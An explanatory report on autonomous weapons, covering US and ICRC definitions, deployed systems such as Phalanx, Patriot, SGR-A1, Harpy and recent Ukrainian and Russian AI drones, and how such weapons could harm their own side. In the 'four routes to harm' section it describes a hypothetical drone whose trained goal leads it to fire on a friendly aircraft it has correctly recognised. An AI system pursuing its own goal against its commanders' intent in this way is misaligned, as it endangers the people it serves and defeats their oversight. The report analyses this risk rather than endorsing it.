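# Autonomous weapons on military bases and overseas, and whether they could be turned against their operators

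## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to turn one against its operators

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, finds and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. These weapons range from simple landmines to drones that search an area for vehicles to hit and radar-directed guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Armed forces keep some of them close to their own people, on ships and around bases, which raises the question of whether one could end up firing on the side that fields it. The answer depends partly on which weapons count as autonomous. International negotiators have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

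### Two definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means using force against them. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version omits "human". The change makes little difference, since the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

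The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which describes weapons that "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The ICRC also explains how the strike comes about, which the American definition does not. Sensors measure some feature of the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radar echo. The weapon compares the measurement with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and attacks if the two match. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a group that works on weapons and humanitarian law, describes the same process in terms of sensors, algorithms and actuators, and emphasises that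 no person evaluates the sensor data before the weapon applies force.

The person who switches on an autonomous weapon therefore knows less about what it will hit than a rifleman knows about his target. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison explains that this person does not know specifically who or what the weapon will strike, or precisely where or when. So a commander can rule out harm to friendly troops only by ruling it out for every strike the weapon might make while it is active.

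### Automatic, remotely piloted and semi-autonomous weapons

Neither the ICRC definition nor the American one depends on a weapon's technical sophistication. The ICRC includes rudimentary weapons and does not require artificial intelligence. The American categories, as the Congressional Research Service points out, rest on the operator's role in choosing targets. In everyday use, by contrast, "automatic" describes a machine with a simple fixed response, such as a landmine, and many people keep "autonomous" for cleverer machines.

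A more useful distinction is between weapons that follow a preset sequence and weapons that respond to their surroundings. The ICRC (2019) described autonomous robotic systems as working without human intervention "based on interaction with their environment". A bomb with a time fuse explodes at the time its user set, but a mine explodes when something treads on it, so the soldier who laid it does not choose the time or the victim.

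Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on how far away its operator is. The Department of Defense defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator who is not on board actively controls. A drone pilot on another continent who picks a target and releases a missile makes the same decision as a pilot in a cockpit, as long as the radio link holds. An aircraft that navigates by itself but waits for a person to choose what to attack is also not autonomous under either definition.

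Semi-autonomous weapons are in between. Under the directive, such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

Soldiers and lawyers often describe these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop", the cycle that runs from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can choose the targets or stop the attack once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" only for weapons with a human out of the loop. The directive also counts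 weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, and the department calls these "operator-supervised".

A person on the loop needs enough time to intervene as well as the authority to do so. The Department of Defense requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A crew with only one second to press a stop button cannot effectively supervise the weapon. A broken radio link can also leave the supervisor out of the loop, even though no one chose that. American planners expect more weapons and targeting systems to move from having a person in the loop to having one on it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A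 Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Four test cases

The ICRC counts the landmine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, because its sensor detects weight and its target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. The Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive, although a mine seems to meet the glossary's definition. The exclusion therefore shows which weapons the policy governs, but very little about how a mine works. A mine is also the simplest example of how a weapon can harm its own side, since it responds to a friendly soldier's weight as it would to an enemy's.

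A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode is autonomous on both definitions. Radar detects a fast object heading for the ship, a computer compares its speed and course with those of a missile, and the gun fires. If the crew can stop the engagement, the gun is operator-supervised. The same gun would be semi-autonomous in a mode where a sailor must choose each target, so autonomy depends more on the mode than on the hardware. The department still treats weapons that have both modes as autonomous when it decides who must approve them.

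If a pilot picks out a truck on a video feed and the drone homes in on it by itself after the signal drops, neither definition counts the drone as autonomous. The directive lists terminal guidance towards a selected target among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, and the ICRC holds that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not alone make a weapon autonomous. But if the drone loses sight of the truck and its software then searches for another vehicle of similar shape, the pilot has not selected what it hits. A drone built to do this has an autonomous mode, whatever its maker calls it. A drone that does it by accident has malfunctioned, but it is still semi-autonomous under the directive because that category depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage.

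Both definitions count a drone as autonomous if it flies to a certain valley with orders to find and attack any tank of a certain model. The directive states explicitly that a model of tank is not a "specific target group", but a particular formation of tanks is. An operator could therefore assign a munition to one column, let the software choose the vehicle, and still be using a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is less clear how the ICRC would classify this munition, because the operator has chosen the column in advance but sensors and a general target profile determine which crew dies. This is probably the largest difference between the two definitions after their treatment of mines.

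The number of autonomous weapons there appear to be also depends on the definition. The Congressional Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, while the ICRC treats increasingly autonomous weapons as already deployed in current conflicts. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the Congressional Research Service separates supervised weapons from autonomous ones and the ICRC does not. Only the ICRC, for example, would count a warship's supervised gun as autonomous.

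The American wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which ended in early September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the definition cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more conservative change, an update of the existing categories. The CSIS proposal has some force where harm to one's own side is concerned, because corrupted targeting software can put friendly troops on a target list even when a person approves every strike.

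### Four routes to harm

A weapon counts as turned against its operators when it harms the people or forces that field it, whether or not anyone meant it to. Only some cases involve a traitor. This can happen by four routes, illustrated below with invented examples.

The simplest way an autonomous weapon can harm its own side is by mistake. For example, an air-defence battery might classify a returning friendly jet as an incoming missile and shoot it down, though nobody, including the commander and the operator, intended to harm their own side.

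Action by an adversary is different because the adversary intends the harm. For example, enemy engineers might broadcast false navigation signals that cause an attack drone to dive on the unit that launched it. The operators may have done nothing wrong.

In misuse by insiders or commanders, someone within the force intends the attack. For example, an officer who has joined a coup could use his own valid codes to send armed drones against a loyal barracks. The drones need not malfunction, since they do what a person with access told them to do.

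The remaining route is software that departs from its commander's intent. For example, a drone rewarded in training for keeping a runway clear might fire on a friendly transport aircraft that it has correctly recognised, even though no person wants it to. The software only has to pursue a goal other than the one its commander had in mind. Whether it can be said to intend the attack is a philosophical question that doesn't affect the danger to the crew.

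This last route is easy to confuse with a mistake. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the weapon would still have fired if it had recognised everyone in front of it correctly. The air-defence battery would have held its fire, but the runway drone would not have. A gun that jams and keeps firing also counts as a mistake, because no goal in its software steers it towards the harm. Routes can also combine, as when an enemy bribes a technician.

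Official American terminology covers the four unevenly. The Department of Defense's list of causes of failure in these weapons includes human error, malfunctions and coding errors, which fall under mistake, and cyber-attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys, which fall under the adversary. Elsewhere in the directive, the department tells testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which bears on the software route. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention deliberate misuse by an authorised person. The department's term "unintended engagement" also fits that case badly, because it means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and the officer in the coup intends to hit the barracks.

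### What must go wrong together

None of these routes leads to harm by itself. Four conditions have to hold at once: the weapon is armed, friendly people are within its reach, it receives or forms an instruction to engage them, and nothing stops it in time. Write A, R, I and N for the four. The chance of harm is then

P(harm) = P(A) × P(R given A) × P(I given A and R) × P(N given A, R and I).

The product is zero if any factor is zero. Each safeguard lowers one factor towards zero, and each route to turning a weapon against its operators raises a factor again in its own way.

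| Condition | A safeguard that breaks it | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is armed | Crews leave it unloaded, or it arms only after flying clear of the launcher | An insider loads and arms it with a valid key |
| Friendly people are within reach | Limits on the area and time in which it can attack | An adversary feeds it a false position, so the permitted area shifts |
| It receives or forms an instruction to engage them | Coded radio signals that identify friends; checks that orders are genuine | Recognition errs; an insider's order is genuine; faulty software disregards a correct identification |
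| Nothing stops it in time | An operator's override, or an automatic shut-off | An adversary jams the link; the insider holds the switch; the engagement is over in seconds |

The first two safeguards offer little protection during an attack when the gun is defending a base, because it has to be loaded and it stands among the people it protects. The risk then depends almost entirely on the last two factors. Suppose, for illustration, that the system wrongly selects a friendly aircraft once in a thousand engagements, and that the crew fails to stop one in ten of those wrong engagements. The chance of harm is then one in ten thousand per engagement, which looks tolerable.

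That figure assumes that the crew is equally likely to stop a wrong engagement however it began. This may be roughly true for honest mistakes. But an enemy who has taken over the command link can use the same access to send a false order and block the order to stop, so the crew's nine-in-ten chance of stepping in falls to almost nothing. An officer who commands both the weapon and its supervisors has the same advantage.

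An adversary also chooses when errors occur, so failure rates from a test range are a poor guide to failure rates in war. The ICRC's 2025 version of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons as reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. The ICRC was writing about danger to civilians, but friendly troops near the weapon face the same faults.

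Safeguards can also weaken a defence. An unloaded gun cannot harm friendly forces, but it cannot stop missiles either. The Department of Defense acknowledges this, saying that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not "never engaging targets". A force therefore has to decide which safeguards to keep during an attack, and the right choice depends on how it fears the weapon could be turned against it. Better recognition of friendly aircraft prevents many mistakes but does not stop a disloyal officer. Requiring two people to approve an order hampers that officer but does not help when the weapon generates the instruction itself. A switch that cuts power to the firing circuit would still work against the runway drone, which recognised the transport and fired anyway, provided that the software cannot affect the switch and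 someone reaches it in time.

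## Where autonomous weapons are deployed today

Armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons other than landmines since at least 1980, when the US Navy began putting an automatic gun called Phalanx on its ships. Most of those in service today still do the same kind of work, shooting at missiles, shells and drones that arrive too fast for a crew to handle one by one. Guard guns and attack drones are closer to the popular picture of a killer robot, but it is often much harder to establish what they do without a person.

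### Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun mounted in the same turret as its radar. It fires 75 rounds a second. Its effective range is just under 1.5 km, so it serves as a ship's last defence when longer-range missiles have missed. In automatic mode it carries out all six stages of an engagement.

The Phalanx gun's search radar detects an object near the ship, and a second radar tracks its range, speed and direction. The computer then classifies the object only by how it moves, checking whether it is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between set limits. Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio query and reply by which other air defences recognise friendly aircraft. A friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship could therefore pass the same tests as a missile.

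The fourth stage, assignment, determines which weapon shoots at which target. A ship's crew or its central combat system may assign a distant missile to a longer-range launcher, and Phalanx engages whatever gets through, starting with the most urgent threat. The gun then fires, while its radar tracks both the shells and the target and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them. Finally, the computer assesses whether the object is still heading for the ship. If it is, the gun keeps firing. If not, the gun turns to the next threat.

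Before any of this happens, the crew chooses the mode, sets the limits and decides whether the gun is live. In manual mode, a sailor must also give the order to fire. In automatic mode, the crew watches and can order the gun to stop.

That last power may be of little use. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses the gun's effective range in about five seconds. Guns of this type usually destroy a missile only in the last 500 metres or so. The missile takes 3.3 seconds to get there from the edge of the gun's range, during which Phalanx can fire about 250 rounds. At 700 metres a second, the missile takes only 1.4 seconds, roughly as long as a shell needs to cover the gun's range. A sailor who first notices a mistake when the gun opens fire is probably too late. The magazine does set a crude limit, since its 1,550 rounds last only about 20 seconds.

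Nearly all large modern warships carry some weapon of this kind. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a 30 mm gun that entered service at about the same time as Phalanx, also handles everything from surveillance to destruction automatically, under human supervision. Other systems fire small missiles instead of shells. These are the best-documented autonomous weapons in service, because navies and manufacturers have described their automatic modes openly for decades.

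The US Army took Phalanx ashore during the Iraq War to protect bases from rockets and mortar bombs. Crews have since used the land version, Centurion, in Afghanistan and in the war with Iran. The naval gun fires solid tungsten rounds that fall into the sea if they miss. Over a base they would fall on soldiers or people living nearby, so Centurion fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air. The gun also has an infrared camera, which lets operators look at an incoming object before they open fire. This check matters more on land because a base often has its own helicopters, transport aircraft and drones overhead, while a ship in open water may have no friendly aircraft nearby. Armies seldom disclose which mode a crew was using, and the gun's design alone does not show how much a person did.

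Patriot works at much longer range. A battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the tracks on screens. In semi-automatic mode, the software sorts and ranks the targets and an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the software also launches the missiles unless the crew intervenes. Crews generally reserve automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which can travel more than a kilometre per second, and are more directly involved when the target is an aircraft. Patriot does use IFF, but its crews still shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

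American Patriot batteries are deployed in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf, often next to the air bases they protect. When Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, about 40 American soldiers stayed behind to defend it with Patriot. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the defense the largest single Patriot engagement in American military history. Such a small group could defend such a large base only because software did most of the tracking and sorting.

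### Counter-drone weapons in the Middle East

Cheap drones have created a different problem for bases. A Shahed, the Iranian propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead into its target, flies slowly enough for a person to decide whether to shoot it down, but dozens may arrive at once. In March 2026, British troops in the Middle East reportedly used a missile launcher called Rapid Sentry to shoot down dozens of drones fired by Iran and its allies.

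The Royal Air Force (RAF) Regiment, which guards British air bases, took Rapid Sentry to Kuwait and other countries in the region. Rapid Sentry holds four short-range missiles, two on each side of a camera unit. To defend against a drone, the troops first find and identify it with ORCUS, a set of sensors that includes a thermal camera. They then try to stop it electronically, with systems such as NINJA, which takes over the radio links of many small commercial drones. If that fails, they fire a Rapid Sentry missile.

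Software helps at each step, but the RAF's account suggests that a person is in the loop. The RAF credits individual operators with bringing down five or more drones each, in some cases in a single night, and calls them aces. It would be unlikely to do so if they had only watched an automatic launcher. This evidence is indirect and comes from a service celebrating its own success, but nothing about Rapid Sentry suggests that it picks its own targets.

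Lasers are newer, and the US Army had sent some to the Middle East by 2024. That year Doug Bush, then the army's head of acquisition, told Forbes that they had shot down drones there. LOCUST, a more recent American laser with a power of 20 kilowatts or more, uses artificial intelligence to help intercept drones. The army received the first two on light vehicles in December 2025. The navy has fired one from the aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush*, and American forces used LOCUST against drones on the Mexican border in August 2026. Software can keep a beam on a moving drone whether a person or the weapon decided to attack it. If a soldier picks the target and the laser only holds its aim, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition.

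Ukraine has gone further in automating the defence itself. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes interceptor drones whose system automates 95% of an interception and has succeeded against Shaheds in combat. Whether these drones count as autonomous depends on the remaining 5%. They are semi-autonomous if it includes a person's choice of target, and autonomous if it covers only preparation and launch.

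### Guard guns in Korea and on the Gaza border

Autonomy is a more serious concern in guard guns, because their targets are people. South Korea began funding the development of one, the SGR-A1, in 2003, and prototypes followed in 2006. Samsung Techwin and Korea University designed it for the Demilitarized Zone, the 250 km long buffer between the two Koreas, which South Korea has to watch with an army about half the size of the North's. Each gun costs about $200,000 and combines cameras, a laser rangefinder, a light machine gun and a grenade launcher. Its makers claim it can detect an intruder up to 4 km away by day and about 2 km by night.

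The SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. It challenges the person to speak an access code and checks the answer by voice recognition. If the person does not give the right code quickly, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons. An operator can talk to the intruder through the gun's microphone and speaker, and can override the gun. The code works as an identification friend or foe (IFF) system for people on foot, but the gun cannot distinguish an infiltrator from a South Korean soldier who is wounded or has forgotten the code.

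Sources disagree on whether the gun can fire without a person's approval. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University stated that a soldier can fire it, or the robot can fire it by itself in a fully automatic mode. The Atlantic, the BBC and NBC later reported the same. Samsung Techwin spokesman Huh Kwang-hak denied this in 2010, telling Popular Science that the robots watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

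Neither side has very good evidence. The project is classified, and even the number of guns in place is unknown. Several news outlets repeated the same claim, but that doesn't mean each inspected the gun independently. Samsung had a commercial interest in calming the public. Both accounts could also be accurate, if the prototype had an automatic firing mode and the army fielded the gun with that mode removed or switched off.

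DoDAAM, the maker of another South Korean gun turret, the Super aEgis II, has sold it to air bases in the United Arab Emirates. A DoDAAM engineer told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, and that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. The company had no technical difficulty with automatic fire, but its customers did not want a gun that might shoot their own staff.

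The Israeli army installed Sentry Tech, a system of remotely operated machine guns, in towers along the fence around Gaza. Linked cameras and other sensors alert a soldier in a control room, and the gun can turn towards what they have detected, but the soldier identifies the person and fires. When the system was new, Defense News reported that the army meant to keep a person in the loop at least during the early phases of deployment, which implies that some planners were considering more automation later. On the public record, though, Sentry Tech is remote-controlled and does not meet the American or the ICRC definition of an autonomous weapon.

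### Anti-radar munitions and long-range attack drones

Offensive weapons that choose their own targets have been on sale since at least the 1990s, when Israel Aerospace Industries began selling Harpy, a loitering munition. The company exported it to several countries, including China and India. Before launch, the crew sets the area to search and the types of radar to attack. Harpy flies to the area and circles, sometimes for hours, until it picks up a matching radar signal, then dives on the source and explodes. If the radar shuts down, Harpy can pull up and resume its search.

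No person approves the attack once Harpy is searching, so it is autonomous on any of the usual definitions. It needs little intelligence because it targets military air-defence radars, and very few other objects transmit like them. This also limits the danger to the side that launches it, which arises mainly where that side or an ally operates a similar radar inside the search area. The same company's later Harop carries a camera, and an operator can choose the target and call off the dive.

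In December 2025, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron of one-way attack drones based in the region. The squadron flies LUCAS, a drone modelled on the Shahed that costs about $35,000. Central Command reported using the drones in combat for the first time during the strikes on Iran that began in late February 2026.

Central Command describes LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously, which probably means that it flies itself. A drone can take off, navigate and dive on coordinates entered by a planner without a pilot, but a person has still selected the target. On that basis, LUCAS is closer to a cheap cruise missile than to Harpy. A software update could let it select targets itself without any change to the airframe, which is one reason photographs reveal so little about a drone's autonomy.

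### Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack by themselves

Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, who flies them by radio or through a long fibre-optic cable. Both sides jam the radio links, often in the last seconds of flight, when the drone is low and close to its target. Engineers responded with what soldiers call "last mile" guidance. The pilot picks out a target on the video feed, and software locks on to its image and steers the drone into it even if the link fails.

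Until now, this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in attack drones, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. These drones are semi-autonomous even after the link fails, although the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Two cases that came to light in summer 2026 seem to involve more autonomy.

A Ukrainian drone company reportedly tested ten quadcopters at the front around the middle of 2024. Its owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist in June 2026 that they operated in a setting he called "Terminator mode". According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said that the drones sent back no video, had no other connection to their operators, and would kill everything they found in a particular area. The company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places the test near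 Bakhmut and gives the reported toll as two Russian soldiers.

The articles reporting that Ukrainian AI-controlled drones killed two Russian soldiers all rely on one drone maker's remarks at a press event, so Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) goes too far in treating the story as the first confirmed case of autonomous machines killing people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably never will, since its official position is that it does not field such weapons. If the drones sent nothing back, somebody must have learned of the deaths in another way, perhaps from a second drone or an intercepted message, but no such evidence has appeared. Even if the account is true, it is a first only for one kind of machine,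 because mines count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition and have been killing people for generations.

The claim still matters for friendly troops because the drones were supposedly programmed to attack every person in an area. Harpy searches for one type of radar, whereas a quadcopter with that instruction does not distinguish between armies. Its own side's soldiers are safe only if the area is set correctly, the drone stays inside it and no friendly patrol has entered it. Nobody could take these conditions for granted near Chasiv Yar, the heavily contested town where the test reportedly took place.

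### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The second case is better documented and involved civilian deaths. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for the New York Times that a small Russian drone, a Molniya, attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station and that, once there, its software picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

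Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other Russian drones that had failed to explode. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for receiving commands. However, Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

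Other evidence comes from statements by Ukrainian officials, who say that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. They also say that its computer was unencrypted, which allowed specialists to read its contents. According to the officials, the specialists found stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could match against its camera view to stay on course, and code indicating the kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

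Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, notes that missing antennas would not by themselves show that a drone chose its target, since it could have been following a preset route. The terrain pictures would not show this by themselves either, because they are an aid to navigation. The case that the drone chose its target therefore rests almost entirely on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. The code is good evidence that the drone could recognise a propane tank. It is an inference that the drone was steering towards one on 6 July, and this is somewhat difficult to check because the drone hit a wall.

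The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the case as established. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research institute, was more careful, telling Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. She called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone more modestly as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

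It is unclear whether the drone meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls it fully autonomous, as do several other outlets. But according to the Ukrainian account, a person chose the petrol station, and the tanks at one station could well count as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If the software would also have attacked any similar tank it passed on the way, the drone was autonomous. The classification depends on how its programmers restricted the search, which nobody has published.

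For the Russian side, the drones' lack of a link to an operator may matter more than how they are labelled, because nobody could have recalled the six drones once they were in the air. No report suggests that any of them harmed Russian troops, and Zaporizhzhia lies well over ten kilometres from the front line, so the final search took place far from Russian soldiers. But the drones had to fly over or near Russian positions to get there, and nobody could have recalled them on that part of the journey either.

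Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army seems to regard autonomous weapons as finished technology. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, against military recruitment offices and petrol stations. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from those attacks. His statement is hard to reconcile with the official Ukrainian position, unless the government distinguishes strictly between testing a weapon and fielding it.

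### The Pentagon's statement about its AI

The United States makes a similar claim about itself. In June 2026, asked about the department's new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a statement carried by NDTV, that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Yet the Phalanx system on American warships selects and strikes targets when in automatic mode, and Patriot can do the same on land.

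The two are consistent if the official's statement is read narrowly, as a claim about AI. In the Pentagon's recent usage, AI mostly means software that learns from data, such as programs that search surveillance images and suggest what to attack. Phalanx follows rules about speed and direction that engineers wrote decades ago, so the statement would not cover it, and the official may well have been right about the newer software. The statement would be false if it covered every American weapon, because under the department's own directive, supervised guns like Phalanx are autonomous.

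This distinction does little for the safety of people near the gun, because a fixed rule and a trained network can both mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The statement also describes the present, while the doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". On the day of the report, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, with human judgment at its centre.

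### How close the weapons are to friendly troops

The table lists where each weapon operates and which friendly people it could reach. For the attack drones, the last column separates the launch from the search for a target, because a drone may be close to its own side during only one of them.

| System | Place | What a person does | Nearness to friendly troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Warships of the US and its allies | Sets the mode and limits; orders fire in manual mode; can stop it in automatic mode | On board the ship it defends |
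| Centurion | Bases in Iraq, Afghanistan and the war with Iran | Can check the target by camera before firing | Inside the base, with friendly aircraft overhead |
| Patriot | Bases and cities in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf | Orders each launch, or can intervene in automatic mode | Beside the base; friendly aircraft fly within its range |
| Rapid Sentry | Kuwait and other Middle Eastern countries | Appears to fire each missile | At or near the base |
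| LOCUST laser | US Army vehicles, an aircraft carrier, the Mexican border | Unclear; software helps with interception | Beside the troops it protects |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Ukraine | Some part of the remaining 5% of the process | Over friendly territory |
| SGR-A1 | Korean Demilitarized Zone | Disputed: either approves each shot or can override the gun | Near South Korean posts and patrols |
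| Sentry Tech | Fence around Gaza | Identifies the target and fires remotely | Near Israeli posts and patrols |
| Harpy | Israel and several importing countries | Sets the search area and radar types before launch | Close at launch; far away while searching, unless a friendly radar is in the area |
| LUCAS | Middle East | Apparently selects the target before launch | Close at launch; far away at the target |
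| "Last mile" drones | Front lines in Ukraine | Picks the target by video | Often close throughout |
| "Terminator mode" quadcopters (one developer's claim) | Near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Chooses the area; nothing after launch | Close to the front line while searching |
| Molniya with an Nvidia computer | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Chooses the site; no link after launch | Near Russian positions on the way; over ten kilometres from the front at the target |

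## How operators limit, stop and override these weapons

Most autonomous weapons spend some of their working life near the troops who use them, so those troops depend on controls that keep the weapons from firing at the wrong people. The controls differ mainly in when they act. Engineers and planners set some long before an attack, crews apply others when they switch the weapon on, and only a few still work once it has started attacking.

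Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over any autonomous system into the operator's ability to predict what it will do where he uses it and his ability to correct it when it does something else. The early controls mostly help with prediction and the late ones with correction. Nearly all of them work by preventing one of the four conditions for harm: the weapon is armed, friendly people are within its reach, it receives or forms an instruction to engage them, and nothing stops it in time.

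### Tests, target libraries and limits set in advance

Testing addresses the third condition, the instruction to engage. Before a weapon is used, engineers test it to find and fix faults that would lead it to pick the wrong target. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of software, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Most presumably never matter, but nobody can test an aircraft in every combination of circumstances to find out. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. The engineers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

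A good test result can also mislead a commander. Scharre points out that someone who would reject a weapon with a one in ten chance of hitting a friendly aircraft might accept a one in 10,000 chance. But if the weapon encountered friendly aircraft a million times during a campaign, it would hit about a hundred aircraft at that rate.

Software also changes after the tests. The Department of Defense wants testers to check after each change that critical safety features still work, and to confirm that a weapon's AI can be quickly reprogrammed with new data. Doing both well is hard in wartime, when a unit may need an update within days because the enemy has changed its drones.

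A target library is a weapon's stored list of things it may attack, such as the radar signals that Harpy searches for. A weapon is much less likely to select a friendly truck if its library contains nothing resembling a truck. This protection disappears when both sides own the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed air-defence radars, so a munition programmed to attack one of those models could endanger either side's batteries. Small drones are even harder to tell apart. *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a U.S. Army manual on defence against drones, warns that friendly and enemy forces may fly the same model.

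Area limits address the second condition by keeping the weapon away from friendly people. Time limits support area limits because people move. Scharre compares Harpy with HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar its crew has already chosen. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. A patrol walking at 5 km/h covers less than 400 metres during HARM's flight and more than 12 km during Harpy's. A planner who checks that an area is clear of friendly troops before launch can therefore be fairly confident that it will stay clear during HARM's flight, but not during Harpy's. An area limit also fails if the weapon's position data is wrong.

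Limiting the number of shots reduces the damage that follows a first wrong attack, but does not prevent that attack. A Harpy can destroy only one wrong target because it destroys itself too. A drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out, and Scharre adds that every other drone with the same software might have the same fault. A commander therefore has to consider how many weapons of one type are active at once, as well as how much ammunition each carries.

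### What the crew sets when it switches the weapon on

The crew first chooses the operating mode. Manual and semi-automatic modes block the third condition until a person gives the order, while in automatic mode the crew has only a veto. This control fails if the crew chooses the wrong mode, or leaves the weapon in automatic mode after an attack has ended and friendly aircraft are returning.

A commander can also restrict the crew through the weapons control status, a standing order that sets which targets air defences may engage. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* gives the NATO meanings of the three levels. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only when under attack or formally ordered to. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have confirmed as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

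The choice between weapons tight and weapons free matters most for unidentified aircraft, which Patriot's software labels "unknown". A friendly jet could easily get that label if its transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, is broken. A crew on weapons tight should leave the jet alone, but a crew on weapons free may shoot it down without breaking any order.

The U.S. Air Force's non-binding advisory *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lists setting the weapons control status among the powers a regional air-defence commander can delegate to the tactical level. A local commander can then tighten the status when he expects friendly aircraft, without waiting for a distant headquarters. But the Air Force also states that every weapons control procedure preserves the right of self-defence. This leaves a serious gap, because a crew that mistakes a friendly jet for an incoming missile believes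 it is under attack and is allowed to shoot even under weapons hold, the tightest status.

Weapons control status is also an order to people, so it restrains an automatic gun only if the crew adjusts the gun's mode and settings to match.

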